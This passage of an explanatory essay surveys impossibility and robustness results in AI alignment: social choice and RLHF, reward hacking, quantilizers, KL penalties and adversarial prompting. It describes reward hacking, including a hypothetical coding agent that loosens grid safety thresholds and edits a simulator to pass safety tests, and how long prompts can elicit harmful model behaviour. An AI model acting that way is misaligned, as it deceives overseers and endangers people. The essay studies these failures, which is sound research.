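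## Whether conflicting human values can be approximately satisfied

The theorems about checking take the alignment target as given. When a system serves many people, someone first has to combine their conflicting preferences into one target, and other impossibility theorems limit how well anyone can do that.

### Arrow's theorem and the reward model

Suppose three people rank three answers that a chatbot could give to a medical question.

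| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | frank answer | cautious answer | refusal |
| Ben | cautious answer | refusal | frank answer |
| Cleo | refusal | frank answer | cautious answer |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo disagree about whether a chatbot should answer a question frankly, answer it cautiously or refuse. Ana and Cleo prefer the frank answer to the cautious one, Ana and Ben prefer the cautious answer to a refusal, and Ben and Cleo prefer a refusal to the frank answer. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever response the chatbot gives, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

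The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this isn't just a quirk of majority voting. His theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, states it with three conditions:

- **Transitivity:** if the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
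- **Unanimity:** if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.

The only rule that always meets all three conditions is a dictatorship, in which the group ranking copies one particular person's. Majority voting on each pair of answers meets independence and unanimity but breaks transitivity for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

Developers face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model* that scores each answer, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Spizzirri points out that the reward model has to combine the incompatible values of many annotators into a single signal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) formalizes the link to voting by proving that alignment is an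 instance of social choice when a linear formula can represent each person's preferences.

RLHF ranks answers by numerical scores, so its rankings are always transitive, but they violate independence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses an earlier finding that a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose three people rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 6 of its 10 comparisons and B wins 7, so B gets the highest score. Without C, A would have beaten B by three votes to two, so adding C reversed their order even though nobody changed their mind about A and B.

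Whether independence matters depends on why people wanted it. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because the theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences and that voters need a reason to be honest. An AI system might learn how much people care as well as how they rank the options.

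### Almost meeting Arrow's conditions

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule other than a dictatorship must fail for at least one set of rankings, but that failure could be rare. If 100 people each pick one of the six rankings of three options at random, any particular set of rankings comes up about once in 10⁷⁸ votes. Few people would object to a rule that failed that rarely.

Mossel proved that a rule that meets independence exactly can almost always avoid intransitive results only if it is close to a rule Arrow's theorem already excludes. If its result differs from that of every excluded rule on at least a given share of random votes, the probability of an intransitive result has a positive minimum. That minimum depends on the share but not on the number of voters, so adding voters can't bring the probability close to zero.

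The minimum can be tiny. For three options, Mossel's has the form e^(−C/d²¹) for some constant C, which is practically zero at d = 0.1 unless C is minuscule. Mossel expected that the true figure was some fixed power of d, and Nathan Keller proved this in *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2010). With k options and another constant C, Keller's minimum is

C(d/k²)³.

For three options and d = 0.1, this is C times about 1.4 in a million. Gil Kalai had proved a stronger result in 2002 for a narrower class of rules, those that rank three options and are equally likely to rank any pair either way. If such a rule gives an intransitive ranking with probability p, it differs from some dictatorship on at most a fraction Kp of the possible combinations of votes, where K is a constant.

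Contradictions are much more common under familiar rules than these minimums suggest. When three people rank three options at random, majority voting produces a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. With a very large number of voters, it does so in about 8.8% of cases. Mossel cites a proof that majority voting has the lowest rate of cycles among the rules in Kalai's class that give no single voter much influence. Arrow's theorem therefore still holds when a small amount of intransitivity is tolerated.

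Not all the excluded rules are dictatorships. One always ranks a certain option last and decides between the other two by majority vote. Mossel calls such rules undesirable, and in an election they would be. But people might well want a chatbot that always ranks instructions for making a nerve agent last, whatever a particular group of raters prefers.

Mossel's theorem relaxes transitivity but requires independence of irrelevant alternatives to hold exactly. RLHF keeps transitivity exact and relaxes independence, so the theorem doesn't show that a reward model must be close to a dictatorship.

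### Preferences that lie along a line

Mossel's voters choose their rankings at random, but real preferences usually have more structure. Suppose a chatbot's possible answers differ only in caution, from level 1 to level 5. Each person has a favourite level and likes an answer less the further it is from that level in either direction. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*.

If five people's favourites are levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the middle favourite is level 3. It beats levels 4 and 5 with the votes of the people at 1, 2 and 3, and it beats levels 1 and 2 with the votes of the person at 3 and the two at 5. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that the middle favourite always wins this way. With an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences never produces a cycle, so it meets all of Arrow's conditions without a dictator.

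The medical answers also seem to lie along a line, with the cautious answer between the frank one and the refusal. Cleo's ranking doesn't fit this order because she puts the middle answer last. If she preferred the cautious answer to the frank one, the cautious answer would beat each of the others by two votes to one.

This way around Arrow's theorem can still work with a few exceptions. If an option beats every rival by more than ten votes among people with single-peaked preferences, adding ten people like Cleo, whose preferences aren't single-peaked, can't reverse the result. Mossel's random voters are much further from the single-peaked pattern. For any ordering of three options along a line, only four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked, and the chance that 100 random voters all have single-peaked preferences on the same line is less than 1 in 100 quadrillion.

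Restricting the scope in this way works only if the options differ along a single dimension. A chatbot's answers can differ in caution, length, political slant and other features, and if two or more of these matter, majorities can again prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Conflicts between principles

Arrow's theorem is about conflicts between people, but one person's principles can conflict too. Eckersley takes several examples from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's work on *population ethics*, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people. The simplest uses four imagined worlds. A welfare level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

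| World | Who lives there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at level 100 |
| 2 | 1 million people at level 101 and a vast number of others at level 1 |
| 3 | as many people as in world 2, all at level 2 |
| 4 | as many people as in world 3, all at level 3 |

Four plausible principles rank these worlds:

- World 2 is at least as good as world 1, since everyone from world 1 is better off and the extra people have lives worth living.
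- World 3 is at least as good as world 2 if there are enough extra people, because it removes a huge inequality and benefits almost everyone.
- World 4 is better than world 3, because everyone is better off.
- World 1 is at least as good as world 4, since no number of lives barely worth living outweighs a population of excellent ones.

Together they make world 4 better than itself, so no consistent ranking satisfies all four.

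Eckersley proposes giving the system an uncertain objective instead of a single ranking. The system might assign a 70% probability to one world being better than another and 30% to the reverse. Each principle then has some probability of being wrong, and a developer might hope to make all four probabilities very small.

Eckersley proves a limit on this. Every complete ranking of the four worlds breaks at least one principle, so the four probabilities of a breach must add up to at least 1:

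b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ ≥ 1.

When four principles conflict in a circle, the probabilities of breaking each one add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 25% or more. A system can reach this limit by dividing its belief equally among four rankings, each of which breaks a different principle. For a circle of n principles, the limit is 1/n. If the developer tolerates at most a 1% chance of breaking any given principle, a system can't meet that standard with four principles. It could with a circle of 100, but the risk would only be spread over more principles, and the probabilities would still add up to at least 1.

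An alternative is an objective that leaves some comparisons undecided. Eckersley shows that it must leave at least two of them undecided. A system that accepts the first three principles has already ranked world 4 above world 1, so it can't remain undecided between those two worlds.

Eckersley concludes that developers should not give high-stakes systems an objective that ranks every outcome. Learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the problem, because a learned reward also gives every outcome a score. He suggests that a system could act when one action is clearly more likely to be best than any other, and otherwise ask for supervision. This is sensible when there is time to ask, but the supervisor then has to break one of the principles, and doing nothing may also break one.

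Some philosophers respond by giving up one of the principles. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system while people disagree so much about which principle to give up. Another response is to restrict the system's scope. The circle depends on comparing populations of different sizes, so it doesn't arise for a system that only chooses between painkillers for the same patients. Eckersley warns that it may arise sooner than people expect, since a system that allocates medical resources can affect how long people live and how many children they have.

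Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents will almost always try to disempower others if their objectives are open-ended and certain, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives.

### How much average welfare is lost

RLHF escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, but it may still serve people badly. Gölz and colleagues measure how badly with *distortion*. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and define

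distortion = best attainable average utility ÷ average utility the method delivers,

taking the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 4 means that some population gets only a quarter of the average it could have had.

The method sees only which of two answers people choose, and their choices are partly random. A user prefers x to y with probability

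1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is the user's utility and β measures how closely choices follow utilities. At β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x 99.3% of the time, while someone who sees a difference of 0.1 chooses the better answer 62% of the time. The person who cares ten times as much moves the result away from 50% only about four times as far.

Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. At β = 5, every answer, including A, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, but A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08. If each user makes one comparison, even unlimited data can't show that A is different. With many answers to choose from, a method will probably pick one of the others, and average welfare will be only 40% of what it could have been.

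Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is about 2.5 at β = 5 and approaches β/2 as β grows. An alternative to RLHF called Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly this. It treats training as a game in which two versions of the chatbot compete to give the answer people prefer. The solution is a mixture of answers that no rival mixture beats more than half the time. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the solution is to give each of the three answers a third of the time.

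The guarantee holds because no rival mixture can beat NLHF's more than half the time, including the one with the highest average utility. If that mixture's average utility were too far above NLHF's, it would win more than half the time, even though comparisons understate how much people care.

| | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion for large β, with no limit on how far training changes the chatbot | between about β and about β²/4 | about β/2 |
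| Distortion for large β, when the chatbot must stay close to its original behaviour | can grow exponentially with β | about β/2 |
| Guaranteed share of the best average at β = 5, with no limit on changes | 16% | 39% |

Developers normally limit how far training moves a chatbot from its original behaviour, and RLHF can then go badly wrong. Suppose there are three answers, and raters nearly always compare A or B with C. Suppose also that 99.98% of users value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the remaining 0.02% value B at 1 and A and C at 0. At β = 10, the minority's strong preference for B makes it beat C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This would do no harm if the chatbot could give C, which scores highest. But if the original chatbot hardly ever gave C and the trained one must stay close to that behaviour, it has to choose between A and B. RLHF picks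 B, which has 1/500 of A's average utility.

The distortion of RLHF can even be unlimited when the pairs of answers that raters see are not drawn independently from the same pool. The exponential result depends on raters seeing a very different mix of answers from the one the original chatbot produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, re-examines the exponential result for a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards. Its subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

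The lower bound comes partly from how little developers know about each user. If they could collect many comparisons of the same answers from each user, they could work out that user's utilities and, in principle, reach a distortion of 1.

The outcome with the highest average utility is also not always the fairest. In the example with a distortion of 2.5, choosing A raises the average but gives 80% of users an answer they consider worthless. Distortion measures how well a method maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities, so it matters less to people who reject that goal.

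### Talking until everyone nearly agrees

Nayebi models a different way of handling disagreement, in which people and AI systems exchange messages until their views are close enough. There are N agents and M tasks, and each task has up to D possible states. For each task, an objective f gives every state a value from 0 to 1. The agents have different information and different starting assumptions, so they disagree about the expected value of f. Agreement means that for every task and every pair of agents i and k,

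Pr(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Suppose a doctor and an AI system are judging how good it would be to operate on a patient, and the answer depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states. With ε = δ = 0.1, the two count as agreeing if their estimates have a more than 90% chance of being within 0.1 of each other.

Nayebi proves that fully rational agents can always reach agreement, and gives an upper bound on the number of messages they need. For two agents and one task, the bound is of the order

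D + 1/(ε²δ²).

| ε and δ | D | 1/(ε²δ²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0.1 | 1,048,576 | 10,000 | 1,058,576 |
| both 0.2 | 1,048,576 | 625 | 1,049,201 |
| both 0.5 | 1,048,576 | 16 | 1,048,592 |

Even a tolerance so loose that it is nearly useless lowers the sum by less than 1%. These figures aren't literal message counts, because the bound leaves out constant factors. But a looser tolerance never reduces D, the term for finding shared starting assumptions, and with 40 facts instead of 20, D would be about a trillion. Agents who already share those assumptions need only the messages in the other part of the formula, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2005.

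An upper bound shows how many messages are enough, and fewer might do. Nayebi's general lower bound, which covers every possible way of communicating, says that in some cases the agents must exchange at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

bits. D doesn't appear in it. It does appear in a lower bound for a narrower class of methods, in which each bit of a message can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor and the agents establish shared assumptions by a particular procedure:

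MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' starting assumptions are. In the hospital example, Dν is about 105,000 if ν is 0.1 and about 105 if ν is 0.0001. Loosening ε from 0.01 to 0.1 saves about 3 bits. Starting from similar assumptions therefore helps far more than accepting a rougher agreement.

Nayebi infers from the general bound that encoding "all human values" is intractable. That follows only if the number of separate values is astronomically large, because the bound grows in proportion to M, the number of values. For 100 values, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 330 million bits, or roughly 40 megabytes, which is far less than a language model's training data. The bound also assumes that every pair of agents has to agree, but a system that follows the middle of a range of opinions doesn't need its users to agree.

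The results are much worse for agents with limited computing power, who have to estimate one another's beliefs by drawing samples. Nayebi's upper bound on their time grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents with shared assumptions and ε = δ = 0.5, one version of this bound exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This too is only an upper bound, but Nayebi also proves that such methods can need exponential time when the agents disagree about a sufficiently rare event.

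Agreement becomes feasible when people choose a small set of values that most of them can accept, the task has structure that lets the agents ignore most of its states, the agents can remember earlier messages and model one another's beliefs, and noise in the messages stays within certain limits. Nayebi describes the results as grounds for cautious optimism under these conditions, and suggests that corrigibility could supply one such small set of values.

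Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues also argue in *Position* that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values to within ε, remain practical to train, and resist adversaries and changes in its inputs. They too allow for some error, up to ε. On their account, developers who want a representative system have to accept more demanding training or less robustness.

### Conflicting standards of fairness

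Fairness in prediction is a useful comparison because researchers have tested how much it helps to allow small violations of conflicting conditions. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied scores that predict, for example, whether a borrower will default, and set three conditions for treating two groups fairly. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of default in both groups. Borrowers who will default should have the same average score in both groups, and so should borrowers who will repay. The three researchers proved that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same default rate.

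They also proved that if a score meets the three conditions to within a small error, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the default rates are nearly equal. As with Arrow's theorem, the impossibility still holds if the allowed error is small enough. But "nearly" can cover a wide range in practice, as a lender's simple yes-or-no warnings show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 300 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
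| Defaulters the lender flags | 240 | 320 |
| Reliable borrowers the lender flags | 110 | 120 |
| Share of defaulters missed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged | 15.7% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 68.6% | 72.7% |

No system that catches some defaulters and wrongly flags some reliable borrowers can make all three percentages exactly equal when the default rates differ. This system keeps each gap below five percentage points, even though it makes many mistakes and the default rates differ by ten points.

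Andrew Bell and colleagues found in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that such cases are common. They allowed a small margin of error between groups and searched for models on five real-world datasets. Even when the groups' underlying rates differed moderately, they found large sets of models that nearly equalised all three percentages.

Larger differences in default rates between groups are harder to accommodate. If 10% of borrowers in one group and 50% in another default, a lender that catches 80% of defaulters in each group, with 70% of its flags correct in each, wrongly flags about 4% of reliable borrowers in the first group and 34% in the second.

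## Whether small errors stay small when something searches for them

A low error rate on ordinary inputs is weak evidence of how a system will behave once an optimiser or an adversary chooses the inputs or outputs. The lender that treated two groups almost equally was dealing with ordinary borrowers, whom nobody had picked to make its errors worse. If a reward model overrates one worthless answer in a million, a chatbot that picks answers at random will almost never give that answer, but one trained to find the highest score might give it every time. Similarly, a person who wants a chatbot to misbehave needs only one input that makes it do so.

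The danger depends on how much more likely the search makes the error. Some methods firmly limit that increase, while others don't limit it at all.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies a machine whose objective covers only some of the things people value. Its example is a content recommendation service whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and variety is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

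Say the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of variety and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

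The objective is useful at first, because the service had neglected revenue and engagement. But the system keeps optimizing past the best balance, and the designers end up worse off than when they started. The score on the objective rises the whole time, so they can't tell from it that the results are getting worse.

The loss in this example is small because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if something the objective omits can fall far enough. For any level of total value, however low, some state scores highest on the objective among all the states that reach that level. From that state, the machine can still cut the omitted good a little further and spend the freed resources on a good the objective counts. This raises the score, so the highest scores lie in states below that level.

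The theorem assumes that people value every good on the list and that resources are limited, so more of one good eventually means less of another. It also assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad. Finally, it assumes that the objective never changes and that the machine pursues it to the limit. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), a summary of the paper's reviews at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, mentions a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

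Tolerating small omissions doesn't help, because an objective that covers 99 out of 100 goods still meets the theorem's conditions. Slightly wrong weights can do much less harm. If the objective in the example included all four goods but gave revenue 10% too much weight, the system would reach a total value of 19.98 out of a possible 20. This supports Grace's reply to the fragility argument, since she expects learned values to be slightly distorted rather than incomplete. However, the loss is this small only because each good becomes harder to increase the more of it there is.

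Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that dropping some of the assumptions allows two remedies. If the machine leaves every omitted good unchanged, any gain on the objective is a real gain. People can also replace the objective at regular intervals, each time listing the goods that matter most then. This works if the machine changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste resources. A wasteful machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Both remedies are hard to apply, because developers may not know what they have omitted and the machine has to let people change its objective.

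### How accurate a proxy has to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if no change in a system's behaviour can raise the proxy score while lowering the true score. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. Any change that raises this proxy gains at least one point and loses at most one, by skipping the kitchen, so the true score can't fall. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

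Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0, even though the owner values it twice as much. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when a system can use any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every behaviour.

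This result uses an exact standard, under which a single reversal makes a proxy hackable even if it barely lowers the true score. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are safe approximately, or under limited optimisation. One approximate guarantee is easy to prove. If the proxy is within η of the true score for every possible behaviour, then the behaviour with the highest proxy score has a true score at most 2η below the best one's. This is because the proxy score can be at most η too high for the chosen behaviour and at most η too low for the best one.

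Developers usually measure a proxy's average error on data like the training data, and they rarely know that it is accurate for every possible behaviour. The average error can be small even when the proxy is badly wrong about something rare. Imagine a reward model that scores every answer correctly from 0 to 1, except for one worthless answer that it scores at 2. If that answer makes up one millionth of the test data, the average error is only 0.000002. A chatbot that maximises the score will still give the worthless answer every time.

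Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error guarantees good behaviour, but how low it has to be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to bad behaviour. Covering rare answers better remedies this. If every answer made up at least 1 in 10,000 of the data, an average error of 0.000002 would limit the error on any single answer to 0.02.

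*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much a looser definition of hackability can help. It uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. The paper proves that rewards repaired by its method are not hackable in this sense. Many developers would be glad to have this guarantee, though it is weaker than unhackability.

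A system can also have the right objective and a slightly wrong model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that when a system can choose from a large enough range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or one of the two rankings ties all the policies. When the system can choose only from a short list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, apart from a degenerate case that the paper corrects, but an unexploitable model does not always exist.

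The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and derives a *safe horizon*, a planning length within which the relaxed condition is guaranteed to hold. Limiting the length makes sense because a world model's errors accumulate with every step, as they do in the bound for Guaranteed Safe AI.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much an objective must convey about what people want before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid's software with the objective of reducing outages. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down parts of itself when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes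 the safety tests. An agent that acted at random would hardly ever get a code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a safe objective must contain at least

D/p

bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D is larger when optimising an arbitrary objective gives worse results and when people demand a better result. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, let the safety threshold be 0.5 and let arbitrary optimisation achieve about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

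Half a gigabyte is much less than the training data of a language model, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. They also suggest that the agent might need a list of millions or billions of safe outcomes, because it can't know in advance which ones are attainable.

These figures depend heavily on assuming that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Human values have much more structure than this. Someone who learns that people object to a poisoned river can infer a lot about poisoned lakes and wells. Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation would solve the problem, but they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a learned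 objective needs an impractical amount of data.

They also prove a more hopeful result. However little information developers can convey, they can construct a proxy that improves on the best outcome an uninformed system could achieve, provided the agent optimises the proxy weakly enough. The theorem doesn't specify how weak the optimisation must be.

### Limits on the search

Two simple methods come with an explicit limit. Both start from a source of behaviour people already trust, such as a model that imitates careful human workers.

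*Best-of-n sampling* draws n answers from the trusted source and keeps the one with the highest score. The chosen answer can be harmful only if at least one of the n answers is. If each answer is harmful with probability p, the chosen one is harmful with probability at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

If p is one in a million and n is 100, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the scores are completely wrong.

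A *quantilizer*, which the computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, ranks the actions the trusted source might take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. In the worst case, all the harmful actions fall within that fraction. A harmful event that had probability p under the trusted source then has probability p/q, and expected harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q. With q at 0.001, a risk of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand.

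These bounds let developers use a measured error rate to limit the errors of a system that optimises. If random tests have established a limit on how often the trusted source fails, dividing that limit by q gives a limit for the quantilizer. This requires no assumption about how the scores go wrong.

The bounds are less useful when errors are common. If 10% of a model's answers are flattering and the reward model overrates flattery, the top-rated of 16 answers could be flattering 81% of the time. Großmann cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found reward hacking under best-of-n sampling, a result compatible with the bound. He also cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues where stronger optimisation first raised and then lowered the score that stood in for the true objective.

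A quantilizer's limit on risk is weaker when it chooses each step of a long task separately. With q at 0.1, choosing a whole plan once multiplies the risk by at most 10, but choosing each of six steps separately can multiply it by as much as 10⁶. Choosing whole plans avoids this, but it limits the system to plans that the trusted source might have produced. A quantilizer that imitates human researchers may find a plan as good as the best in a thousand, but it's unlikely to find one that no researcher would ever think of.

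### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat a penalty

Chatbot developers commonly use a softer limit. They reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original. They measure the distance with *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of how much more or less likely each answer has become.

Because KL divergence is an average, it can allow a very large change in the probability of a rare event. A model at a KL divergence of 1 from the original can make a one-in-a-million event happen more than 9% of the time. A quantilizer with q at 0.37 is at the same distance from its trusted source, but it can make the event at most 2.7 times as likely.

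*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty's success depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. For instance, if the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t², it overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points.

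A trained model that gives such answers once in every 1,000 replies raises its average score by at least 1,000 points and adds only about 0.02 to the KL divergence. Even a penalty of 10,000 points per unit of divergence would take away only about 200 of those points. Users gain nothing, because 99.9% of the replies are the same as before and the rest may be worthless. If the answers were rarer and more overrated, the score would be higher still and the divergence would shrink towards zero.

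When errors are *light-tailed*, the penalty makes it pointless to give a vastly overrated answer occasionally. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, an answer overrated by a million points is so improbable that giving it once in every 1,000 replies would add about 500 million units of divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can lead to models that are as useful as one likes.

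They also measured the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but warned that future sources of reward may have heavy tails, which are common in the real world. Capping the reward would remove the tail. If the reward model could overrate answers by at most 10 points, giving such answers once in every 1,000 replies would add at most 0.01 points to the average reward. A cap doesn't fix smaller errors that occur often.

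### Agents that do not look for flaws in their own judgement

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2022 that much of this worry assumes an unnecessary design, in which an agent searches all possible plans for the one that a grader scores highest. The grader must be right about every plan, including bizarre ones, because the agent will pick a bad plan if the grader mistakenly scores it highest.

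Turner points out that people don't work this way. A father who loves his daughter has imperfect judgement about what is good for her, and some clever plan would probably fool him into harming her, but he doesn't go looking for that plan. If he realised that a plan seemed good only because it exploited a flaw in his judgement, he would reject it, because he cares about his daughter and not about his opinion of the plan. An AI with values of this kind wouldn't need a grader that is right about every plan.

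This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all imperfect values must end in disaster. It drops the assumption in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that the machine pushes a fixed score to its limit. But it is an argument about how an agent might think, and it doesn't bound the agent's errors.

It also leaves other searches in place. An agent that compares many plans will tend to choose one it overrates, even without trying to. If all the plans are equally good and the agent's estimates have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans will seem about 2.5 points better than it is, and the best-looking of a million about 4.9 points better. That increase is modest, but heavy-tailed errors would make it much larger. The developers also search when they train the agent to get high scores from a reward model, and they may end up with an agent that cares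 about the score. A swindler might also search for a plan that fools the father and offer it to him.

### Inputs that an adversary chooses

A developer can make a system optimise less, but has no such control over how hard an attacker searches. Großmann reports a theorem by Wolf and colleagues (2023) showing that, in their model, a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour that a language model has some probability of showing, however small. Conitzer and colleagues quote the conclusion that merely reducing undesirable behaviour "is not safe against adversarial prompting attacks".

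Wolf and colleagues treat the language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. As the model reads a prompt, it gives more weight to whichever component fits the text better. If an attacker can write sentences that each double the odds in favour of the bad component, 20 sentences raise its weight from one in a million to about a half. Reducing the initial weight to one in a trillion only increases the number of sentences needed to 40.

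A small error rate on ordinary prompts therefore gives little protection by itself. It helps considerably if the developer also limits prompt length. With a limit of ten sentences and an initial weight of one in a million, the bad component's weight in this example can rise only to about 1 in 1,000. The theorem also wouldn't apply if training removed the bad component completely, or if a real model stopped shifting towards it after a few sentences.

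Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, doubt that current training removes anything completely. They call alignment *support-preserving* if it makes some outputs less likely but none impossible. Harmful outputs then keep a probability above zero. This result is true but weak, because that probability may be tiny. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and training makes each of them 500 million times less likely, only about 2 answers in 100 billion are harmful. On ordinary prompts, a standard that allows a small probability of harm easily accommodates this result. To cover hostile prompts, the limit on that probability has to hold for every prompt an attacker might send.

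Dutt and colleagues also argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times always leaves some minimum rate of harm. This is false in general, because a filter can replace every answer with a fixed refusal. Their more careful theorem compares filters with an ideal one that removes exactly the harmful answers, so a filter that refuses everything also fails. The proof uses cryptography to construct cases in which an answer's harmfulness depends on a hidden feature that no efficient filter can detect.

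They then tested filters on several language models, using prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. One filter sampled up to 64 answers from the model and picked the one with the lowest risk score, which was based on keywords.

| Model | Harmful with 1 answer | Harmful with 16 answers | Harmful with 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion parameters) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

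Dutt and colleagues interpret the slower decline as a "harm floor", but the data don't show that support-preserving alignment causes it. If each answer independently had a 42% chance of being harmful, a filter that could detect harm would return a harmful answer only when all 64 were harmful, which has a chance of about 1 in 10²⁴. The remaining 26% must therefore come mostly from harm that the filter failed to detect, or from prompts to which almost every answer was harmful. The larger model's rate was still falling when the experiment stopped. Dutt and colleagues labelled harm with keywords rather than human judges, and they caution that their figures are not definitive lower bounds.

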